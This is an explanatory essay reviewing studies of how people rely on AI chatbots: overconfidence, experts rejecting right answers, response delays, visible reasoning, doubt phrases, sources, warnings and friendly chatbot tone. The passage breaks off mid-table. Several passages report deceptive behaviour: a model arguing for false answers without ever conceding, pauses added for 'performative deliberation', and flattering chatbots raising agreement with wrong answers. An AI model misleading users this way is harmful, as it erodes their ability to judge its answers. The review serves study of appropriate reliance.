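The title of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, overstates the evidence. Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI, and offered a bonus for accurately estimating their scores. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions, and people without it by 3.9. ChatGPT raised scores by more than three questions but did not make people better or worse at estimating them.

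In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), by contrast, 704 people took a final test and on average underestimated how well they had done, whether or not they had used AI. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well for people who had used AI without extra help (area under the curve 0.70) as for people who had not used it (0.75), and the difference was not statistically significant. Whether people overrate themselves seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the AI.

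In the first LSAT study, participants who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, although they scored no better. The correlation was 0.21, so reported understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants who said they were good at critically appraising AI were more confident overall but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

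People rated their own AI literacy on the questionnaire, so those who overrate themselves in general could have scored high on both measures. The result therefore doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, though it does suggest that knowing how a model works is different from knowing whether its latest answer is right.

People can also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On the easier versions, they predicted 20%, and the actual rate was 38%. The researchers found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. People who underestimate how often they use a chatbot may also underestimate how many of its errors they accept.

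### Experts who reject right answers

Underreliance can be just as harmful, and experts may be especially prone to it because they usually have their own answer. In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written descriptions of patients and scored their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

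The trial can't show how many doctors saw the right diagnosis and rejected it, though some probably did. When GPT-4 worked alone, it answered a prompt that the researchers had written carefully. The doctors wrote their own prompts and may have asked narrower questions, so some may never have received a diagnosis to reject. The scores also gave credit for listing the evidence for and against each possibility, so a doctor could agree with GPT-4's diagnosis and still score lower.

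Research on radiologists gives more direct evidence of underreliance. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that an AI judged chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists in their experiment, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two opinions as independent although both came from the same image. The AI gave probabilities without explanations, so a chatbot that argues for its diagnosis might have had more influence.

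Ordinary people also reject right answers when they feel sure of their own. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants received bare verdicts that were always right, and learned after each question that the verdict had been correct. When a verdict contradicted an answer they felt confident about, they followed it 32% of the time on the first question and 28% on the fourth. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability tended to rely on AI too little. What the AI concludes may also matter, since *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI's confident judgements when these were accusations.

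These results seem to contradict those of Shaw and Nave, whose participants accepted most of what the chatbot told them. But those participants chose to ask, often about a puzzle they may not have solved, and they received an explanation with the answer. Underreliance is more common when people have already reached an answer, feel sure of it, and see only a verdict that contradicts it. This roughly describes a doctor with a diagnosis in mind, but usually not someone asking about an unfamiliar subject.

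A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Fernandes and colleagues call a gain over people alone augmentation, and a gain over the better of the two synergy. Combining people and AI tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

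We would expect that pattern if people can't tell when to override an AI. But the averages don't show how much of the loss came from rejecting right answers, since people can also do worse by accepting wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own. Most of the experiments also used classification or prediction tools, not chatbots.

In the more detailed datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, which separate the two mistakes, rejecting right answers hurt people's results more than accepting wrong ones. In the second LSAT study, by contrast, people with ChatGPT averaged 13.3, close to ChatGPT's own average of 13.7, and about 59% of them beat that average. As models improve, users' own judgement will add less on many tasks, and overriding the model without good reason will be more likely to replace a right answer.

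### Planted errors and everyday ones

Researchers plant errors because accurate models make too few to study. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave each participant ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. If a model were wrong on 5% of such questions, about 60% of participants would see no errors in a random set of ten. Making about half the answers wrong solves this problem, but participants then see a chatbot that errs much more often than usual.

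How useful a given level of skill is depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it is wrong half the time, someone who follows right and wrong advice at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first study will reject about ten wrong answers and four right ones out of every 100. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the same person will reject one wrong answer and seven right ones. Those seven unnecessary rejections may be acceptable if the person then looks up the answers, but not if they guess instead.

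People's habits would probably change, though. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen the model get four answers right relied on it more. Users of an accurate chatbot would therefore probably reject fewer right answers and accept a larger share of its rare errors.

Planted errors also follow a different pattern from the errors real models make. Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzles the chatbot would get wrong, so a hard puzzle was no more likely to have a wrong answer than an easy one. This isolated the effect of wrong advice, but it removed a clue that users of real models have. Current models make more mistakes about obscure facts than popular ones, and users can learn to be more careful with obscure facts, though few know enough about an obscure subject to notice what is wrong.

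Newer models may also give users fewer clues when they are wrong. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to argue for a false answer, it conceded in 4.6% of conversations about the questions they also used with GPT-5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, which covered both true and false answers. It was following instructions, but users could no longer look for a concession as a sign that the answer was false.

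The errors on the film questions depended on the model. Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the six questions. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but were often right about the others. Had they used one of these models, many participants who accepted the answer without checking would have been correct.

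People also discriminate poorly when the errors are the model's own rather than planted by researchers. In both the LSAT study with ChatGPT and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. The models in those experiments got roughly a third to a half of the questions wrong, so users had far more errors to notice than they would with a current model on everyday questions.

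## Does the speed of an answer tell users anything?

Users who can't judge an answer from its content may look for other signs of reliability, and response time is one of the easiest to notice. A quick reply may suggest competence, as when a pharmacist answers a routine question without looking anything up, or carelessness, as when a mechanic names the fault without opening the bonnet. A slow reply can likewise suggest difficulty or care.

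### Slow people and slow algorithms

People interpret the same delay differently depending on whether a person or an algorithm caused it. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) showed this in seven studies with 1,928 people, before language-model chatbots were common. In the first study, participants imagined working in university admissions. They read that a colleague or an algorithm had predicted how well each of six students would do, sometimes "immediately" and sometimes "after a long pause". They rated a colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones, and an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate.

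A later study on sales forecasts looked for the reason. About four in five participants thought forecasting was difficult for a person, and a similar share thought it was easy for an algorithm. They took a long pause as a sign of effort in both cases, but only a person's effort made them expect a better forecast. On a seven-point scale of accuracy, they rated slow human forecasts 4.85 and quick ones 3.34, while they rated slow algorithmic forecasts 4.69 and quick ones 4.91.

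Efendić and colleagues then told participants how hard each prediction was. When predictions were difficult, because little information was available, participants rated slow ones as more accurate than quick ones. There was no clear sign that this difference depended on whether a person or an algorithm had made the prediction. How people interpret a delay therefore seems to depend on how hard they think the task is.

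In another study, 236 people judged an algorithm's forecasts for 12 football matches. For every match, half the participants read that the forecast had come quickly, and the other half read that it had come slowly. The slow forecasts got lower ratings, and the gap grew from 0.44 points on the first match to 0.78 on the last. The matches had not been played yet, so participants became more distrustful just from reading about more delays, without any evidence that the slow forecasts were worse.

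In most of these studies, participants read a description of the speed rather than experiencing the wait. The algorithms also made forecasts, which people regard as calculation. Someone who asks a chatbot how to advise a friend on a career change may consider that a hard task, and on this account would be more likely to see a pause as a good sign.

### Waiting for the first word

In a more recent experiment, people who waited for a chatbot's reply did see the delay as a good sign. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, gave 240 American adults three tasks to complete with GPT-4o. Some participants had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. Each participant waited about 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply,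 and the rest followed at the same pace for everyone.

| Rating out of 7 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies less thoughtful than either of the other groups did. They also rated them less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did (6.19 versus 6.44). The same model wrote all the replies, and the longer delays involved no extra reasoning because the researchers' server just held back the text for the set time.

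These differences are small. Ratings of trust in the information did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants sent about as many messages and copied and pasted about as often whatever the delay. Copying text is only a rough sign of reliance, though, and because a slogan has no correct answer, the study could not measure whether participants wrongly rejected one.

The researchers asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was "thinking" or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection, most often after the longest waits.

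Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow some replies. They also warn that this can deceive users, and cite the term "performative deliberation" for pauses that make a system seem to reason when it doesn't. If the practice spread, users would have another reason to object, because they couldn't tell an added delay from time the model spent working on the problem.

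### The same text, delivered in two ways

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to an answer's speed or its content, because the two tend to vary together. Long answers take longer to generate, hard questions tend to get long answers, and models that reason more are often slower and better.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, avoided this problem by using records from compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models, see the answers side by side and can vote for the better one. In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When someone asked a question that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly chose either to replay a stored answer or to have the model write a new one, which appeared on the screen as it was written.

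The designers had meant replays to appear gradually too, but the software cut the pauses short. Half of the replays finished within 0.3 seconds, while half of the new answers to the same set of questions finished within 4.3 seconds. The designers also expected that visitors might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable. If so, the replays should have done at least as well as the new answers.

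When visitors chose between a replayed answer and a new one, the replay won only 22% of the 474 votes. Comparing answers to the same question and leaving out ties, Chen, Zhu and Zheng estimate that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

They also compared 265 texts that had received votes both when streamed onto the screen as the model wrote them and when replayed by the site. The same texts won 57% of their votes when streamed live and 29% when replayed. In the labels visitors could attach to explain their votes, they were 23 points less likely to call the same text complete when it was replayed, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

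Speed can't have made the text less accurate. A stored answer to a question like "What is today's date?" could be out of date, but leaving out such questions barely changed the main result. The random draw is good evidence that the delivery caused the difference, and the comparison of identical texts rules out differences in wording as the explanation.

It is less clear that visitors were more doubtful of the replayed answers. Most visitors didn't vote. The labels were optional and came with the vote, so some people may have chosen a winner first and then looked for a reason. Many of the questions were also short and easy, and the ten most common accounted for 62% of the answers in the draw. When the question is the capital of France, few people would doubt the answer because it appeared too quickly.

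Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer two explanations for why text that appears gradually does better. The first is that streaming may make a chatbot seem to work harder. In experiments by Ryan Buell and Michael Norton, people valued a travel website more when they watched it search than when it gave them identical results at once, an effect called the labour illusion. The second is that text is easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace, while people may skim a block that arrives all at once. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, readers gave the highest ratings to text that appeared slightly faster than average reading speed.

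The two explanations have different implications for discrimination. If users infer effort from the display, they are judging the answer by something unrelated to whether it is right. But if they read more attentively because the text unfolds, they might notice more of its errors. The votes can't show which happened.

### When the server is busy

Replays removed the gradual display. Chen, Zhu and Zheng studied 324,029 conversations on the same website to find out whether a longer wait matters when text does appear gradually. They worked out how long each answer would normally take, given the model, the length of the text and the amount of reasoning. They then checked how slow that model had been for other visitors on the same day. If it was slow for everyone, the cause was probably a busy server rather than one visitor's question.

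Answers that took longer on busy days did not win noticeably more or fewer votes. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so a large benefit from waiting is unlikely. Answers on busy days also contained slightly less reasoning, so the comparison did not hold content perfectly constant.

Longer waits had a clearer effect on whether people asked a second question. About 23% of visitors did, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations.

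Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Across 4.4 million replies from 2023 to 2025, users were less likely to send another message when congestion had slowed the reply. The effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4 and later models, the estimate based on congestion was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

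Some users leave a conversation because they have what they need, and others because they are tired of waiting, so leaving doesn't necessarily mean they distrust the answer. The results suggest that long waits discourage follow-up questions, possibly including ones that would have exposed a mistake.

These findings are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, who delayed only the first word. Congestion lengthened the total time to the last word, and replays changed how the text appeared. People may react differently to each of these changes, so no single study shows that users prefer fast answers or slow ones.

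### Does it help to see the reasoning?

Many chatbots fill the wait with text about what the model is doing, but some of this text has no bearing on whether the answer is right. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. Before each reply, some participants saw a short statement for five seconds saying that the chatbot aimed to be caring or to draw on expert knowledge. The caring statements made the chatbot seem warmer and the expert ones made it seem more competent, although the researchers used the same instructions to generate everyone's advice.

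Showing users a model's actual reasoning can also make them more likely to accept its answer, even when they have good grounds to overrule it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to predict which job candidates a company would hire. Participants decided once alone and again after seeing an AI's recommendation. For the second half of the candidates, they also saw a score for how well the candidate's character suited the job. This was the most important of the three scores, and the researchers told participants that the AI didn't have it.

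In the second half, people's final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation and 81.7% when they also saw its full reasoning. A version about a third as long, with one line of reasoning instead of three, had nearly the same effect. The extra score improved accuracy in every group, but by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning and only 15.0 with the full version. Part of that difference may be because the reasoning had already helped people a little in the first half, when following the AI was usually wise. The higher agreement with the AI in the second half is more direct evidence that the reasoning made people give too little weight to their own information.

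Neither figure shows whether people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the science but could seldom solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers. The sensitivity figures in the table are new calculations from the published rates.

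| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

The table doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that a model's reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so their ability to tell them apart improved about as much as it did with arguments on both sides. But with only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, either improvement could be due to chance. The table fits the conclusion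 better for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones.

People also seem to have put too much weight on whether the reasoning made sense to them. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI reached it, and 36% of the time when they didn't. The published figures imply that error rates differed much less, with about 45% of answers wrong in the first group and about 56% in the second.

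Most chatbot users see only a summary of the reasoning, which helped less in this experiment than the full reasoning did. A summary can leave out false starts and contradictions that might have made a reader suspicious. But full reasoning can run to many pages, and few people would read it to check a simple fact such as a train time.

Even people who read a model's reasoning often miss its errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one everyday moral situation, with a model's verdict and the reasoning behind it. They planted errors in some of the reasoning and asked all participants whether the reasoning they saw contained a mistake.

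| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Left out an important step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants noticed most of the contradictions and invented details, which are visible on the page or clash with the situation described. A missing step leaves nothing to notice, and Park, Deng and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common of the three errors in models' reasoning in practice. People also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. These rates probably overstate what users would catch on their own, since chatbot users aren't asked to look for mistakes.

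A model's signs of hesitation are a poor substitute for checking its steps. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small test of ways to display reasoning, some participants became more doubtful after seeing a model check itself repeatedly. But *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that a model's expressions of doubt often don't predict whether its answer is right.

Visible reasoning gives users more evidence than the wait for an answer does, because they can check its claims against what they know. But it also makes an answer more persuasive. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites work in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones convincing.

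### What caused the wait?

Users can learn something about an answer from its speed only if whatever made it fast or slow also affects how likely it is to be right. Extra reasoning does, because it makes models more accurate on many questions. A busy server, a stored answer or a pause added by a designer usually doesn't.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions of similar difficulty. It reasons about 50 of them and gets 90% right, then answers the other 50 without reasoning and gets 70% right. If only reasoning causes long waits, users can tell the two groups apart by how long they wait. Now suppose a busy server delays half of the answers given without reasoning, while the chatbot has stored half of the reasoned answers and shows them instantly. The 50 slow answers and the 50 instant ones now each include 25 of each kind. Both groups are 80% right, so users can no longer judge accuracy by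 the wait.

The wait can also mislead users. If the system uses reasoning only for hard questions, its slow answers may be wrong more often than its quick ones, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

Past experience may help explain why people react to delays that contain no information. Someone who has used a reasoning mode may have learned that better answers take longer, and could reasonably expect the same of a similar chatbot. That expectation misled participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues because the researchers had set the delay themselves. In everyday use, people usually can't tell whether they are waiting for the model or for the server. A timer that counted only reasoning would be more useful than the total wait, but it still wouldn't show whether the question was hard.

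### The missing experiment

These studies of waiting measured ratings, votes and whether people kept chatting. None tested whether a delay helps chatbot users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A vote for whichever of two answers looks more complete doesn't show whether the voter would have acted on either.

A direct test would vary correctness and delay independently. Researchers would choose questions with known answers, have the chatbot answer some correctly and some wrongly, and randomize the delay. Participants would first give their own answers, as in the standard design.

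Suppose people accepted 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones after a short wait, and 88% and 72% after a long one. The long wait would have made them more trusting, but their sensitivity would be about 0.6 after either wait. If they instead accepted 88% of right answers and only 50% of wrong ones after the long wait, their sensitivity would have doubled to about 1.2. A survey of how thoughtful the answers seemed could give the same result in both scenarios.

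Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose a related test. Readers would see an answer appear either at a readable pace or mostly in one burst. They would then estimate how likely a particular claim in it was to be correct, before giving any overall opinion. Half would learn beforehand that software set the pace, regardless of how much work the model had done. If knowing this weakened the display's effect, readers had probably been inferring the model's effort from the pace.

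The closest precedent, from before today's chatbots, is *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which found that slower responses helped people judge how accurate an algorithm was. The researchers were interested in slowness as a chance to reflect rather than as a sign of quality. Someone who waits 20 seconds for an answer can use the time to work out their own, and will then be better able to spot a mistake even if the delay was random.

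An experiment could separate these two effects by giving some participants the answer at once but making them wait 20 seconds before they accept or reject it. They would have the same time to think, but no reason to believe that the model had spent it reasoning. Another group could use a chatbot whose delays did depend on how much it reasoned, and find out after each question whether it had been right. Only that group could show whether people learn to use a delay when it is informative.

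## What helps people catch wrong answers and keep right ones?

Designers can easily make people more cautious about a chatbot, but caution alone may make them reject more right answers than wrong ones. If a warning made a user who accepts everything reject a fifth of the answers at random, a study that counted only accepted errors would find a 20% drop in overreliance, even though the user had also rejected a fifth of the right answers. A better test of a remedy is whether it improves discrimination, the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

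### Telling users that the model is unsure

One simple remedy is for a model to express doubt in its wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, giving 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Half the answers were right. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with an expression of doubt, either personal ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could also look things up.

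| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, personal doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |

The people without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% shows how often people reached the same answers on their own.

Personal doubt lowered agreement and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The additional answers people rejected must have been mostly wrong, because the search engine was right exactly half the time, and rejecting right and wrong answers equally would have left accuracy unchanged. People can't have learned from the wording which answers were wrong, since the researchers chose at random which ones would sound unsure.

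The most likely explanation is that doubt prompted people to check. Participants in the personal-doubt group reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that sounded unsure and 23% of the others. But they were about equally accurate on both, so the occasional doubt may have made them more careful with every question. The doubt also made them less keen to use the search engine. Impersonal doubt had weaker, statistically insignificant effects, but the two wordings did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a model should write "I'm not sure" instead of "It's not clear".

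The exact phrase that opens an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on an answer 96% of the time when it opened with "I am certain it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and only 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The last phrase works almost like a refusal to answer, and "I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt in the chat models' own replies. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with more than 70% of the answers that sounded unsure. Those answers went on to give details and links, and some people probably checked the answers and found that they were right.

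A phrase that expresses doubt can help users find errors only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong, and models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are wrong. If 60% of the answers a model marks as unsure are right, a user with no better source will lose more than they gain by discarding them all.

The effect may also depend on context. *Rel-A.I* (2024), a framework by Zhou and colleagues, examines how reliance varies with factors such as the question's subject and how competent the model seems. A phrase that works well for trivia may therefore need retesting before a company uses it for medical advice.

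Displays of uncertainty can also lower people's confidence whether the AI is right or wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw no uncertainty information rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.25 out of 5. A single uncertainty estimate for the whole response lowered this to 4.09, and a more detailed format lowered it to 3.96. Neither drop depended significantly on whether the AI was right, so there was no sign that the displays made people doubt wrong answers in particular.

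### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most chatbots already add an explanation to their answers, and many add links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. They looked for sources and grew wary when the model contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 American adults, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The sensitivity figures in the table are new calculations from the published rates.

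| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 |

Two of the sensitivity figures are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The differences between rows are more informative than the individual figures.

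Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions, which can help them find errors. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

Sources were better at helping people catch wrong answers and keep right ones. On their own, they raised acceptance of right answers by six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. When Theta also gave an explanation, adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by six points and barely changed acceptance of right ones.

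Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, though, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and ignored them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because careful people click more. Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

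Links can also persuade people who don't open them. Participants wrote that Theta's answers seemed more credible when it supplied sources, and some treated missing links as a warning sign. Judging answers by whether they had links was reasonable in this experiment, where the links were real and mostly accurate, but it would make people worse at spotting wrong answers if a chatbot attached invented or irrelevant links to them.

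Which combination is best depends on the model's accuracy. With Theta, people got 53% of the questions right when they saw sources alone and 52% when they saw sources with an explanation. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 71% right with sources alone and 77% with both, because keeping right answers would matter more than catching the few wrong ones. If they instead accepted every answer, they would get 95% right.

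Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. People can catch a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject if they read closely enough, as with errors in a model's visible reasoning.

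The comparison is limited because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a contradiction in its explanation. Nine of the 12 wrong answers also had consistent explanations, so consistency doesn't prove that an answer is right.

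### Making people stop and think

If people accept errors because they don't think hard enough, an interface could make them think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues studied decisions about nutrition to test *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that interrupt quick acceptance. For example, an interface might ask people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion, or make them wait for it. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), the features reduced overreliance. But such features add mental work, and people tend to rate them poorly. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* adds that they can cause underreliance.

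That risk arises because a person who must answer first becomes more attached to that answer, whether it is right or wrong. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of predictions about defendants is consistent with this, since answering first did not help people choose when to follow the AI. Forcing people to think helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only if they know something relevant, so it would not help someone check the time of the last train if they didn't know the timetable.

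Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the time and effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefits. They used mazes. Finding a way through a large maze may take several minutes, but following a route someone else has drawn takes seconds, and a route that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. They argue that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI.

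This helps explain why Theta's explanations helped people so little. A paragraph of plausible facts gives readers more claims to check and no quicker way to check them. A link takes them closer to something they can compare with the answer, and a contradiction lets them find a fault without leaving the page. The account also fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more wrong advice when they received money and feedback, although there the reward for being right changed, not the effort of checking.

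Later experiments tested similar ideas on language models. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews one by Bo and colleagues, who gave people a language model's advice on LSAT questions and numerical estimates. They compared three interventions: adding a disclaimer, highlighting parts of the advice, and leaving out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the rest. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. An evaluation that measured only how many errors people accepted would have missed this failure.

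### General and specific warnings

A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes costs a company almost nothing, but it gives users very little information because it applies equally to every answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues found that information about the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

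Specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. But someone has to find the weaknesses first and revise the descriptions whenever the model changes.

Blanchard and colleagues also point out that a remedy can fail at several stages. A user may never doubt the answer. They may doubt it but not check it, check it without finding the error, or find the error and still use the answer. Nearly all the studies in the review measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so they can't show which stage a remedy changed.

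### Who checks?

*The Decision to Verify* recorded checking directly, using a browser extension to log the pages people visited. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right about three of them. They could open a web search with a button next to the chatbot or use any other source.

Among the participants, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for each of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Checking was therefore mostly a personal habit, and it was poorly targeted, since people who checked everything put as much effort into checking right answers as wrong ones.

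People checked more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this judgement was a poor guide to its errors. Those who thought a question was hard agreed with the chatbot less often whether it was right or wrong, so their doubts helped them reject some wrong answers but also led them to reject some right ones.

Familiarity with AI seems to have been more useful. The researchers asked people how well they understood seven AI and chatbot terms. People who rated their understanding higher were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do significantly worse when it was right. This suggests they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the study can't show that learning the terms caused this. In the LSAT study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who reported more technical understanding did no better.

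Looking things up did not reliably help either. People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, but those who opened more ordinary web pages were not. This is probably because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results, so a hurried search could easily confirm the error. For example, when asked which country has the most forest per person, the chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which has a lot of forest but is part of France. To catch such errors, people need a source that doesn't repeat them and must notice exactly what the question asked.

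The result for AI tools doesn't show that a second chatbot is generally a better check than a web page. People chose what to consult, and two models can make the same mistake. The questions were also deliberately tricky, with conflicting sources. A timetable or an official guide would settle many everyday questions more easily.

### Friendly and attentive chatbots

A chatbot's manner can change how readily people accept its answers. *The Decision to Verify* gave half its participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one. The warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic, but otherwise gave the same answers. When the answers were wrong, people agreed with the warm chatbot more often. In the paper's statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement.

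The same paper treats this as a form of overreliance, but warmth also increased the odds of agreeing with right answers by a factor of about 1.9, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That estimate is so close to the one for wrong answers that warmth probably made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong. It did not significantly change how likely they were to check.

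Some chatbots also ask questions before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how these questions affect what people do next. Each of their 180 participants read three plans for everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or arranging a dinner. One plan met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a plan for a smart lock might allow two weeks for installation when the request set a limit of one week. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed those preferences in its plan.

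| | Accepted good plans | Accepted faulty plans | Time spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
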